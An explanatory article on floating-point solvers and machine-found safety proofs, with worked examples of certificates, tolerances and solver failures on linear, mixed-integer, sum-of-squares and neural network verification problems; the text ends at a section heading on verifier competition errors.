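# Can we trust machine-found proofs of safety produced by floating-point solvers?

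## What is a machine-found safety proof, and why is it computed with rounded numbers?

A machine-found safety proof is a mathematical argument, found by a computer search, that a system can never do a specified harmful thing. The system may be a controller steering a vehicle, an ordinary program or a neural network. Engineers want such proofs for aircraft and other machines whose failures can kill people, because a proof covers every state or input in a stated range, while tests and simulations cover only the cases tried.

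ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, shows the kind of claim involved. It is a network for avoiding mid-air collisions that takes five measurements of an intruding aircraft's position and motion and picks one of five advisories. Its engineers wrote down nine properties (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing.

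Many such proofs come from numerical solvers, programs that search for numbers satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver returns a certificate, which is a set of numbers or a proof object that anyone can use to check the claim without repeating the search. Nearly all of these solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds most results, so a certificate can be slightly wrong, in which case it may not prove anything.

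### Finding a certificate and checking one

Computer scientists call a program that returns evidence along with its answer a certifying algorithm. A simple example, also used in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), is the extended Euclidean algorithm for greatest common divisors. Given 252 and 198, it returns 18 together with the multipliers 4 and −5. Even if the program has bugs, a reader who knows nothing about the algorithm can verify this answer by checking that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side of that equation, so it must also divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

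For safety claims, the gap between finding and checking is much wider. Deciding whether a neural network can violate a property is NP-complete even for simple networks, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. If a violation exists, the evidence is a single input that anyone can check by running it through the network, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out. If none exists, the evidence has to rule out every input. Verifiers that split the problem into cases can record that evidence as a tree, with a small certificate at the end of each branch. Checking is easier than finding because it involves no search, and each branch is quick to check, but the tree may have a very large number of branches.

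### Multipliers for linear inequalities

Suppose a single number x describes the state of a system, and the unsafe states are those with 3x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.34. The second condition is equivalent to −x ≤ −0.34. Multiplying 3x ≤ 1 by 1/3 and −x ≤ −0.34 by 1, then adding the results, cancels x and leaves 0 ≤ 1/3 − 0.34 = −1/150, which is false. Any x satisfying both conditions would make this inequality true, so no unsafe state exists. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1/3, 1), and its margin, or room for error, is 1/150.

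The general case has the same shape. Write the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v is the list of unknowns. A certificate that they have no solution is a list of multipliers y with

y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0, yᵀb < 0.

The multipliers can't be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would flip an inequality. The conditions suffice because if some v satisfied Av ≤ b, then 0 = yᵀAv ≤ yᵀb < 0, a contradiction. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a checker that only tests these three conditions in exact arithmetic, using fractions with no rounding.

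Farkas' lemma guarantees the converse, that multipliers of this kind exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. If the entries of A and b are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too, and with d unknowns at most d + 1 of them need to be nonzero. So in principle, requiring a certificate doesn't exclude any true claim that is purely linear.

In mixed-integer problems, some unknowns must be whole numbers, and multipliers alone may not be enough to prove that no solution exists. For example, no whole number satisfies 1/3 ≤ x ≤ 2/3, but no multipliers can refute these inequalities directly because fractions such as x = 1/2 satisfy them. A solver instead splits the problem into the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 and refutes each with its own multipliers. Splitting repeatedly in this way, called branch and bound, produces the proof trees mentioned above.

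### Output bounds for a neural network

The standard claim about a network f is that every input satisfying a condition P gives an output satisfying a condition Q: for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)). Many of the networks in this literature are built from ReLU units, which compute z = max(0, s) from an incoming value s. Such a unit is linear on either side of zero, and that lets linear methods in. If s lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, a switch δ that is either 0 or 1 describes the unit exactly:

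z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ s − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces z = s, and δ = 0 forces z = 0. A network with N such units has up to 2ᴺ switch settings, so many verifiers begin by dropping the switch and replacing the graph of each unit with the smallest triangle that contains it, whose upper edge is z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). The constraints are then all linear, and a certificate for an output bound cᵀv ≤ τ is again a list of multipliers y, this time with y ≥ 0, yᵀA = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ τ.

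Suppose a toy network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs z − x/2, where z = max(0, x), and the claim is that the output never exceeds 0.6. The upper edge of the triangle is z ≤ (x + 1)/2. Subtracting x/2 from both sides shows that the output is at most 1/2, which proves the claim with a single multiplier equal to 1.

Interval arithmetic needs less computation. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in turn. Here it finds that z lies between 0 and 1 and that −x/2 lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the output is at most 3/2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the intervals don't record that z and x rise together. Some methods therefore pass shapes that can record such relationships through the layers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026)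 uses zonotopes, which are projections of higher-dimensional cubes, to enclose all the outputs that a set of inputs can produce.

### Sums of squares

Many physical systems obey polynomial equations, and for these the basic task is to show that a polynomial is never negative. A sum-of-squares certificate does so by writing the polynomial as h₁² + h₂² + … + hₛ². Finding the squares comes down to finding a matrix. Let m be the vector of all monomials (products of powers of the variables) up to half the degree of the polynomial f. Then f is a sum of squares exactly when

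f = mᵀQm for some positive semidefinite Q,

that is, for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalue. Q is called the Gram matrix. A valid certificate has to pass two tests: the matrix must be positive semidefinite, and multiplying out mᵀQm must reproduce every coefficient of f exactly.

Cifuentes, Kahle and Parrilo (2018), in *Sums of Squares in Macaulay2*, work through the polynomial 2x⁴ + 5y⁴ − 2x²y² + 2x³y. Their software ends up with

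5(y² − (83/200)x²)² + (43/20)(xy + (20/43)x²)² + (231773/344000)x⁴,

and a patient reader can expand this by hand and recover the original. The awkward fractions are a trace of how it was made. The solver's own output was a matrix of floating-point numbers, and the software then looked for a nearby matrix of fractions that passed both tests.

To prove that a polynomial q is nonnegative on the region where p₁ ≥ 0, …, pₖ ≥ 0, but not necessarily elsewhere, we look for sums of squares σ₀, …, σₖ with q = σ₀ + σ₁p₁ + … + σₖpₖ. Every term on the right is nonnegative on the region, so q is too. The σs serve the same purpose as the multipliers for linear inequalities, but we no longer have the guarantee from Farkas' lemma that they exist whenever the claim is true. Hilbert showed that some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not mean the claim is false.

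The search for a Gram matrix is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which the unknown is a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. The usual solvers satisfy its constraints only approximately, so a bound they report "need not be a valid bound" (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, 2026, *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules*).

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

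A control system changes over time according to a rule ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x. Safety here means that no path starting in a set of initial states ever reaches a set of unsafe ones. Following every path is hopeless. A barrier certificate avoids the need to, using a single function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
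- ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The Lie derivative, ∇B·f, is the rate at which B changes along a path. A path that starts with B ≤ 0 would have to cross the surface B = 0 to reach an unsafe state, but B is always falling on that surface, so the path cannot reach one. *BarrierBench* (2025) credits this theorem to Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie, who published it in 2004.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simple enough to follow almost by hand. The state has two coordinates. The system starts within 3/5 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller and a function that amounts, up to a change of sign, to B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so the barrier is the unit circle. The initial disc lies inside this circle, and the unsafe disc, whose nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin, lies outside it.

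The last condition to show is that B decreases everywhere on the circle. The controller adds at least 1 to the rate of decrease there, a cross term subtracts at most 7/10, and a damping term involving a cosine is never negative. B therefore decreases at a rate of at least 3/10, which is the condition's margin.

A Lyapunov function V certifies stability, the property that a system stays near its resting point when nudged. For a system ẋ = f(x) with its resting point at 0, the conditions are V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and ∇V·f ≤ 0. If the last inequality is strict away from 0, nearby states also drift back to rest. For a linear system ẋ = Mx, we can try V = xᵀPx. The strict conditions then require P to have only positive eigenvalues and MᵀP + PM only negative ones. Semidefinite solvers handle this kind of condition.

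Barrier certificates are a good example of how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check it. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, replace the third condition with ∇B·f − λB < 0 on the whole domain, where λ is another polynomial to be found. Because the unknowns B and λ multiply each other, the search leads to a bilinear matrix inequality, a class of problem that is NP-hard. Once B is fixed, the remaining unknowns appear only linearly, so the problem becomes convex and solvers can handle it efficiently. Ren and Zhao trained a language model to guess B and left the convex part to a solver. A bad guess does no harm as long as the check is reliable, but the check is itself a semidefinite program, which standard solvers solve in rounded arithmetic.

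### Floating-point numbers

Floating-point numbers are the most common way of approximating real numbers on a computer (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, *Floating-point arithmetic*, 2023). Each consists of a sign, a fixed number p of binary digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020) uses a toy system with p = 3. Its only numbers from 1/2 to 1 are 1/2, 5/8, 3/4, 7/8 and 1, which are 1/8 apart, and between 1 and 2 the spacing doubles to 1/4. The gaps grow with the size of the numbers, while the relative precision stays roughly constant.

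The unit roundoff, u = 2⁻ᵖ, bounds the relative error of rounding to the nearest such number. Double precision, the usual format in numerical solvers, has p = 53 and so u ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Single precision, common in neural networks, has p = 24 and u ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸. The standard model of rounding error, as *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) presents it, is that for each of the four basic operations

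computed result = (exact result) × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

provided the result is neither too large nor too small for the format.

A single operation is therefore very accurate, but a sequence of them may not be. In double precision, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. As a result, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Every step obeys the standard model, and the addition in the first sum has a relative error of less than 2⁻⁵³. But subtracting 2⁵³ leaves an error as large as the correct answer. Gurobi, which makes a commercial optimization solver, warns its users that 10¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ similarly evaluates to 10¹⁰.

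So the order of additions can change the answer, which never happens with real numbers. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) describes what remains of ordinary algebra as "an algebraic object with almost no structure". This matters in practice because parallel processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging neural networks, doesn't record an order.

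Rounding affects even the small certificate (1/3, 1). The fraction 1/3 has no finite binary expansion, and the nearest double-precision number is (1 − 2⁻⁵⁴)/3. With that multiplier, the x terms no longer cancel. The two inequalities now sum to approximately −2⁻⁵⁴x ≤ −1/150, which holds for values of x above about 1.2 × 10¹⁴. The leftover 2⁻⁵⁴ is a residual, the amount by which a computed answer fails to satisfy an equation. Because of it, the certificate exactly as stored no longer proves that there are no unsafe states. If x is known to stay below a million, the proof can be repaired, because the leftover term is then far smaller than the margin of 1/150.

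### Why solvers round, and what a tolerance is

Solvers use rounded numbers mainly for speed. Processors carry out double-precision operations directly in hardware, and every number takes up the same amount of memory. Exact fractions get longer as a calculation proceeds. For example, 1/3 + 1/7 is 10/21, and after thousands of steps the denominators can have thousands of digits.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) compares exact and floating-point solving in SCIP, an open-source solver for mixed-integer problems. Version 10.0 added a mode that solves linear mixed-integer problems exactly. On a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 instances and the default floating-point mode solved 342. Exact solving was roughly ten times slower than the default. Part of the difference comes from techniques that the exact mode lacks, and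 when neither mode used them, exact solving was three to four times slower. That slowdown is tolerable for a safety proof, though probably not for most other uses of solvers, and virtually all mixed-integer solvers still compute in floating point.

A semidefinite program may have only irrational solutions even when its data are rational. For example, constraints on two small matrices with whole-number coefficients can force an unknown to equal √2. This can't happen with a linear program, which always has a rational solution if its data are rational and it has any solution. The usual algorithms for semidefinite programs also approach a solution in steps and stop when they are close enough, so the result would be approximate even if each step were exact.

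Rounding leaves small residuals almost everywhere, so a solver that accepted only exact answers would reject nearly all of them. Solvers therefore use a tolerance, the largest constraint violation they treat as zero. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives defaults of 10⁻⁶ for ordinary constraints and 10⁻⁵ for the requirement that a number be whole. If the unsafe states in the example were instead defined by 3x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.3333334, there would still be none, but x = 0.3333334 would violate 3x ≤ 1 by only 0.0000002. A solver with the default tolerance might report it as an unsafe state, which would be a false alarm. The dangerous mistake is accepting a certificate whose conditions hold only to within the tolerance.

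Small rounding errors are harmless in most uses, such as a delivery schedule that breaks a constraint by one part in a million. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) found that the overwhelming majority of SCIP's floating-point decisions were also correct in exact arithmetic, though the solver wrongly discarded some cases. But a safety proof is a claim about all cases, and a wrongly discarded case may contain the unsafe state. Gurobi states in *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* that, for mixed-integer models, it cannot provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal.

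### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A verifier or checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A verifier is complete if, in principle, it decides every claim of its kind. Interval arithmetic on the toy network was sound but not complete, because its bound of 3/2 was correct but left the true claim about 0.6 undecided. Splitting into cases by whether each ReLU unit is on or off gives a complete method, but it may take exponential time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Both terms usually describe a method that computes with exact real numbers, so a floating-point implementation of that method may lack either property.

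The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to guarantee its conclusion. If a solver only answers "safe", the trusted base includes the whole solver, and Hojny and colleagues consider it currently impossible to formally verify that a program as complex as SCIP has no errors. If the solver also supplies a certificate, a much smaller checker can replace it in the trusted base.

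In their work on control systems, Cao and colleagues separate two requirements for soundness. The conditions on B or V must imply safety or stability, and the particular function must meet those conditions. They proved the implications once in Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel (the small part that decides whether to accept a proof) checks every step. Checking the particular functions for their 81 verified systems involved 296 conditions, and for 253 of these they relied on SMT solvers, programs that decide logical formulas about numbers. The results therefore depend on those solvers being correct, as well as the Lean kernel.

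### Four places where error can enter

The claim about 3x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.34 is small enough to show each of them separately.

The solver can be wrong. It may return multipliers that don't satisfy the conditions, or discard a case that contains a solution.

The checker can also be wrong, particularly if it rounds. Suppose it receives the stored multiplier (1 − 2⁻⁵⁴)/3 and multiplies it by 3 in double precision. The exact product is 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴, which rounds to 1, so the terms appear to cancel perfectly and the checker accepts a certificate that a checker using exact arithmetic would reject. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the proof checker built into Marabou, a well-known neural network verifier, computes in floating point.

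The running system can differ from the system in the proof. The proof treats 3x as an exact product of real numbers. A program that computes it in single precision makes a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, which a margin of 1/150 easily absorbs. A large neural network performs millions of these operations, in an order that depends on the hardware and on libraries that round differently. The accumulated error may therefore be much larger, and the margin may also be much smaller.

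The proved statement can also be the wrong one. If the danger begins at 0.33 but an engineer typed 0.34, then x = 0.33 is an unsafe state, even though the proof about 0.34 is correct. Using exact arithmetic throughout would not reveal the mistake.

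## How can a solver report a valid certificate for a false claim?

An optimization solver stops and reports success when a few error measures fall below its tolerance. *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies* (Kočvara, 2026) lists the standard measures for semidefinite programs, the kind used to find sum-of-squares certificates: the residuals in the equations, the most negative eigenvalue of each matrix, and the gap between two estimates of the optimal value that should agree at the solution. When these are all small, there may well be an exact certificate close to the solver's answer, but they can also be small when no exact certificate exists and the claim is false.

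### A slightly negative eigenvalue

Take the claim that f = x² − 2x + 1 − 10⁻⁹ is never negative. It is false, because f = (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁹, which equals −10⁻⁹ at x = 1 and stays negative for all x within about 0.00003 of 1. With the monomials 1 and x, the coefficients of f leave no freedom in the Gram matrix. Its rows have to be

(1 − 10⁻⁹, −1) and (−1, 1).

The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to 2 − 10⁻⁹ and multiply to −10⁻⁹, so they are approximately 2 and −5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ treats the second eigenvalue as zero and accepts the matrix as positive semidefinite. The matrix also reproduces every coefficient of f, so the coefficient residual is exactly zero.

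The error can also be in the coefficients. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is positive semidefinite, but it gives (x − 1)², whose constant term differs from that of f by 10⁻⁹. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts this error too. Someone who checked only the coefficients given by the first matrix, or only the eigenvalues of the second, would find no error.

If a barrier certificate requires f ≥ 0 at every state and f is negative at even one, the barrier theorem doesn't apply. The system may still be safe, but this certificate doesn't prove it.

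### Small residuals that become large

Now let f = 1 − 10⁻⁸x⁶, and suppose the solver returns the single square 1². The only error is 10⁻⁸ in the coefficient of x⁶. For x between −1 and 1, this changes the value of f by at most 10⁻⁸. But at x = 100, x⁶ is 10¹², so the error is 10⁴ and f is −9,999. The polynomial turns negative at about x = 21.5.

We therefore can't judge whether a tolerance on coefficients is small enough until we know how large x can get. Rescaling the variables helps. For example, substituting x = 100t turns the term into 10⁴t⁶, whose coefficient is too large for a solver to treat as zero.

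Badly scaled data cause similar trouble in linear constraints. For example, suppose the upper bound u in the ReLU constraint z ≤ uδ is a million. A solver with Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁵ can then accept a switch of δ = 10⁻⁵ as zero, so a unit treated as off can output 10. Some error measures also divide by the size of the data. The ones Kočvara uses divide the most negative eigenvalue of a matrix by 1 plus the size of the problem's data vector. If that vector has size 10⁶, an eigenvalue of −0.01 meets a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

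Floating-point solvers have reported solutions to chip-verification problems that have none. Tobias Achterberg collected problems that ask whether a simple arithmetic unit can violate a given property, so "no solution" means the design is correct. One of them, alu10_7, has no solution by construction, and its largest coefficient is about a million times its smallest. In *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming*, Cook, Koch and colleagues ran SCIP and the commercial solver CPLEX on it under various settings and got three different "optimal" values, 83, 84 and 91. The solutions violated the constraints by amounts within the tolerance. Alexander Hoen and Ambros Gleixner, who wrote the 2024 analysis of SCIP's decisions mentioned earlier, ran SCIP on a related problem that also has no solution, alu10_1, and got a solution with value 86. When they reordered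 the variables and constraints, SCIP correctly reported that there was no solution.

These errors are only false alarms. The next two mechanisms can lead a solver to certify an unsafe design.

### Feasible sets with no interior

The true claim that x² − 2x + 1 is never negative has exactly one Gram matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and eigenvalues 0 and 2. That matrix is the only valid certificate, so an arbitrarily small change to the problem can leave none. Lowering the constant term by 10⁻⁹ does this and produces the false claim from the first example. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ cannot distinguish the two claims, because they differ by less than its tolerance.

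The error in the optimal value can also be much larger than the tolerance. Suppose we want the largest t for which the matrix with rows

(0, t) and (t, a)

is positive semidefinite, where a can be any number. The determinant is −t², which must not be negative, so t = 0 is the only possibility. Now let the top-left entry be wrong by 10⁻⁸. The condition becomes t² ≤ 10⁻⁸a, which permits t = 1 with a = 10⁸, or t = 100 with a = 10¹². An error that the solver regards as zero has changed the optimum from 0 to infinity.

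Most semidefinite solvers use interior-point methods, which keep every eigenvalue positive while they approach the solution. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) describes these methods assuming that both the problem and its dual have a strictly feasible solution, one whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues. The examples above have no such solution. The solver instead optimizes over points that satisfy the constraints to within its tolerance. The title of *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) expresses a similar diagnosis, that the solver is in effect working on a slightly different problem from the one it was given.

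In 2012, Waki, Nakata and Muramatsu found that interior-point solvers gave incorrect bounds on polynomial optimization problems or didn't converge, and they studied the effect of extra precision. More recently, Kočvara examined how current solvers fail on these kinds of problems.

### "Optimal" at the wrong value

Kočvara used three problems in which the true minimum of a polynomial is 0. The standard method, the moment-SOS hierarchy, looks for the largest lower bound that has a sum-of-squares certificate of limited degree. Raising this limit, called the order ω, improves the bound, which in these problems approaches 0 without reaching it.

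The first problem is to minimize 1 − x² subject to (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0. Didier Henrion proved that the best bound at order ω is exactly −1/(ω(ω − 2)), so we can measure a solver's error. At order 11 the best bound is −1/99, or about −0.0101. Seven solvers gave the following results.

| Solver | Reported status | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| DSDP | optimal | −0.0101 |
| Hypatia | optimal | −0.0128 |
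| CSDP | almost optimal | −0.0150 and −0.0165 |
| MOSEK | slow progress | −0.0153 |
| Clarabel | almost optimal | −0.0191 |
| COSMO | optimal | −0.0469 |
| SCS | optimal | −0.0609 |

Three of the four solvers that reported "optimal" were wrong, and SCS was off by a factor of six. Hypatia's two estimates, −0.01280 and −0.01283, were nearly equal even though both were off by more than a quarter, so a small gap between them is no evidence of accuracy.

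The way the bounds improve with the order doesn't reliably expose the problem either. CSDP's and MOSEK's values formed smooth curves heading towards zero, which Kočvara calls false convergence. CSDP's bounds shrank roughly like 1/ω, while the true ones shrink like 1/ω². On the third problem, both solvers' bounds stayed near −0.01 from order 7 onwards, and by order 15 they were about ten times too low.

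Most of these errors only weaken the bound. A lower bound of −0.0609 is weaker than −0.0101, but it is still true. The second problem, which minimizes (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) over a square, produced some values that were too high. At order 8, one of CSDP's two values was −4.41 × 10⁻⁵, while a high-precision calculation put the best provable bound at −4.51 × 10⁻⁵. CSDP's bound is true, since the minimum is 0, but no exact certificate of that order can prove it. At order 30, one of CSDP's values was +1.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is false as a lower bound because the polynomial is zero on the edges of the square. The other value was still negative, and CSDP was no longer converging properly by that order, so a careful user would have had some warning.

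This can happen partly because the matrices get larger while the answer gets smaller. In the first problem at order 9, the Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of 169,000 and the answer is −0.0159, about ten million times smaller in magnitude, so an error that is tiny compared with the matrix can be large compared with the answer.

The solver also loses digits at each step. An interior-point method repeatedly solves a linear system built from the Gram matrix and a matching matrix from the dual problem. Rounding affects the result more when these matrices have large condition numbers, the ratios of their largest to their smallest nonzero eigenvalues. In the first problem, the product of the two condition numbers grew from about 10⁴ at order 5 to 1.4 × 10⁸ at order 9, while the relative error of CSDP's bound grew from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.14. In the third problem, the product reached 5.7 × 10¹⁵ at order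 6, enough to lose nearly all of the 16 digits in double precision, and the error was 0.70. Solvers have ways to solve such a system more accurately, but these can't correct errors in the numbers used to build it.

Kočvara treats the product as a warning sign but doesn't claim it bounds the error. These are also only three problems, all of a type known to be difficult, so we can learn from them how current solvers fail but not how often.

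### Cases that a mixed-integer solver wrongly discards

A branch-and-bound solver closes a case when the linear relaxation, which ignores the whole-number requirement, has no solution, happens to give whole numbers, or has a best possible value no better than the best solution found so far. As Hoen and Gleixner point out, the choice of where to split is harmless, because any sequence of splits still covers every case. But the three tests for closing a case all involve rounding and tolerances, so the solver can close one by mistake.

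If a solver accepts a slightly infeasible solution, it may later discard a case that contains the real optimum. The solver compares the remaining cases with that solution's value, which may be better than any feasible solution can achieve.

Errors can enter during presolve, when the solver simplifies the problem before the search begins, for instance by tightening the bounds on each unknown. If an unknown must be a whole number, the solver can round its bounds, which can turn a tiny error into an error of 1. For example, if x is a whole number and 0.1x ≥ 0.1 + 0.2, then x can be 3 or more. But in double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and dividing by 0.1 gives 3.0000000000000004. The solver then rounds this bound up to 4 and loses the solution x = 3. Solvers can guard against this by subtracting a small tolerance before rounding up, which works as long as the accumulated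 error is smaller than the tolerance.

Cook and colleagues describe a case where presolve apparently went wrong. Two versions of CPLEX reported that ns2122603, a problem in the MIPLIB 2010 benchmark library, had no solution, and the people who compiled the library believed this. With presolve switched off, CPLEX quickly found a solution. On another problem in the library, SCIP reported an optimal solution under its default settings, while CPLEX reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded. With presolve and cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation) switched off, SCIP instead reported that the problem was unbounded.

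Bad scaling is not necessary for this kind of failure. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, gave an example with small whole-number coefficients on which many of the leading solvers failed. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs*, an entry in the model library of an optimization software company, writes it out. There are 20 whole-number unknowns. The first 13 lie between 0 and 10 and the rest between 0 and a million. The task is to make x₂₀ as large as possible subject to

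7x₁ − x₂ ≥ 5,
−6xᵢ₋₁ + 7xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ ≥ 7 for even i and −7 for odd i (i = 2, …, 19),
−6x₁₈ − 17x₁₉ + 3x₂₀ ≥ −23.

The only solution is 1, 2, 1, 2, …, 1, 2, so the answer is x₂₀ = 2.

Let yᵢ be the amount by which xᵢ differs from that solution. The constraints allow the step from each y to the next to be up to six times the previous step. After 19 such steps, a starting difference of only 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ can grow to almost a million. The relaxation therefore includes a point with x₁ ≈ 1.0000000014 and x₂₀ = 1,000,000. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts that value of x₁ as a whole number. The next whole number, x₁ = 2, is impossible because it would require x₂₀ to be at least 6¹⁹ larger, or about 6 × 10¹⁴.

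If the solver fixes x₁ at exactly 1, the relaxation shrinks to a single point at which all 20 constraints hold with equality. This is the mixed-integer version of a feasible set with no interior. A tiny rounding error in the wrong direction makes the set empty, and the solver reports that there is no solution. Cook and colleagues ran SCIP and CPLEX on the problem, each with five groups of settings. At least one run found the solution, and at least one reported that none existed. GAMS notes that tighter upper bounds on the unknowns avoid the difficulty in practice, presumably because they leave less room for the differences to grow.

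### How often this happens

Hoen and Gleixner ran a stripped-down version of SCIP, without cutting planes, and used exact methods to check every closed case in its search trees. They tested 57 problems that are easy for SCIP and 50 chosen because they are numerically difficult.

On the easy problems, SCIP closed about 20 million cases and made 40 wrong decisions, all in two problems. Its final answer was still correct for one of the two and off by about 10⁻⁸ for the other. Cook and colleagues had earlier compared final answers on the same 57 problems and found 12 differences between floating-point and exact results, none significant.

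About 0.005 percent of the 8.4 million cases closed in the difficult problems were closed wrongly. The error rate per problem is what matters for a safety proof, and 20 of the 50 runs finished with at least one wrong decision. Five more contained one when time ran out. The worst kind of failure occurred in the problem AIM-200. SCIP wrongly closed one case out of 7,414 and reported that the problem had no solution, although it has one and its optimal value is 200. The same thing happened after Hoen and Gleixner reordered the problem. If a solution had represented an unsafe state, SCIP would have certified an unsafe system. AIM-200's nonzero coefficients differ by at most a factor of two, so a check for badly scaled data would not have flagged it.

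The 40 percent failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary problems, since Cook and colleagues chose this collection partly because solvers disagreed on it. Still, such problems are not rare. MIPLIB 2017 labels 193 of its problems as numerically troublesome. When Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP 10.0 with version 9.0 in 2025, they excluded 1 of 1,047 runs on linear problems and 36 of 845 on nonlinear ones because the results were numerically inconsistent. The nonlinear figure is more relevant to safety conditions for physical systems, which are often nonlinear.

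### Tighter tolerances and more digits

A stricter tolerance would catch the first example but not every false claim. A tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would reject an eigenvalue of −5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the solver would still accept (x − 1)² − 10⁻¹¹, whose Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of about −5 × 10⁻¹². Any tolerance above zero lets some false claim of this form pass. Setting the tolerance below the rounding error does not help either. For a matrix with an eigenvalue of 169,000, such as the one in Kočvara's first problem, double precision cannot reliably distinguish a zero eigenvalue from one of around −10⁻¹¹.

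Hoen and Gleixner tightened SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. On AIM-200 and five other difficult problems, SCIP then either found a solution that they could make exact or ran out of time. The wrong decision on one of the easy problems also disappeared. But SCIP still returned slightly infeasible solutions for other problems, including one of the chip designs. It also had to explore many more cases, which took longer and created new opportunities for error. For one problem, blend2, they could no longer verify the result.

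When rounding causes the error, using more digits addresses it more directly. Kočvara ran the solver Loraine in an extended format that represents each number as four double-precision numbers, with a stopping tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶. On the first problem, its bounds matched Henrion's formula to about a dozen digits, even at orders where the bounds from CSDP and MOSEK were several times too low. The stricter tolerance also mattered. On the second problem at order 9, Loraine's Gram matrix appeared to have 51 positive eigenvalues when the solver stopped at 10⁻⁶, but 39 of them were artifacts of stopping early, and only 12 remained at 10⁻¹⁶.

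This is strong evidence about the true values, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a bound is roughly right, but it is not a proof. Kočvara's high-precision results also agree with simple formulas for the bounds in the second and third problems (apart from two low orders in the second), but Kočvara still calls those formulas conjectures. At any fixed precision, some differences are too small for a solver to detect, and separating (x − 1)² from (x − 1)² − 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would take still more digits.

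Extra digits also can't undo errors made before the solver starts using them. Hojny and colleagues point out that reading in the problem is the first step that can introduce an error. If a program stores a coefficient of 1/3 in double precision and then passes it to a high-precision solver, the solver will give a very accurate answer to a slightly different problem. Extra digits don't fix a programming mistake in presolve either.

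Smaller residuals make it easier to complete a proof when the claim holds with some margin. For (x − 1)² + 10⁻⁶, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and errors of 10⁻⁸ in the entries cannot make it negative. But someone has to bound the errors rigorously and compare them with that margin. A solver's stopping test doesn't do this, and Henrion and colleagues note that its tolerances alone provide no such guarantee.

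## How often do neural network verifiers certify something false?

Nobody knows the overall rate, but researchers have found several leading verifiers certifying false claims. In the best-documented case from ordinary use, the cause was a programming mistake unrelated to rounding. Rounding becomes a serious problem when someone deliberately exploits it, and two research groups have used it to defeat a well-known verifier.

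Many verifiers call a solver such as Gurobi and inherit its errors, and they can also introduce errors when they translate a network into constraints. When a verifier reports a violation, it returns an input that anyone can check, but a verdict of "safe" usually comes with no certificate, so users have to take it on trust.

### Wrong answers in the yearly competition

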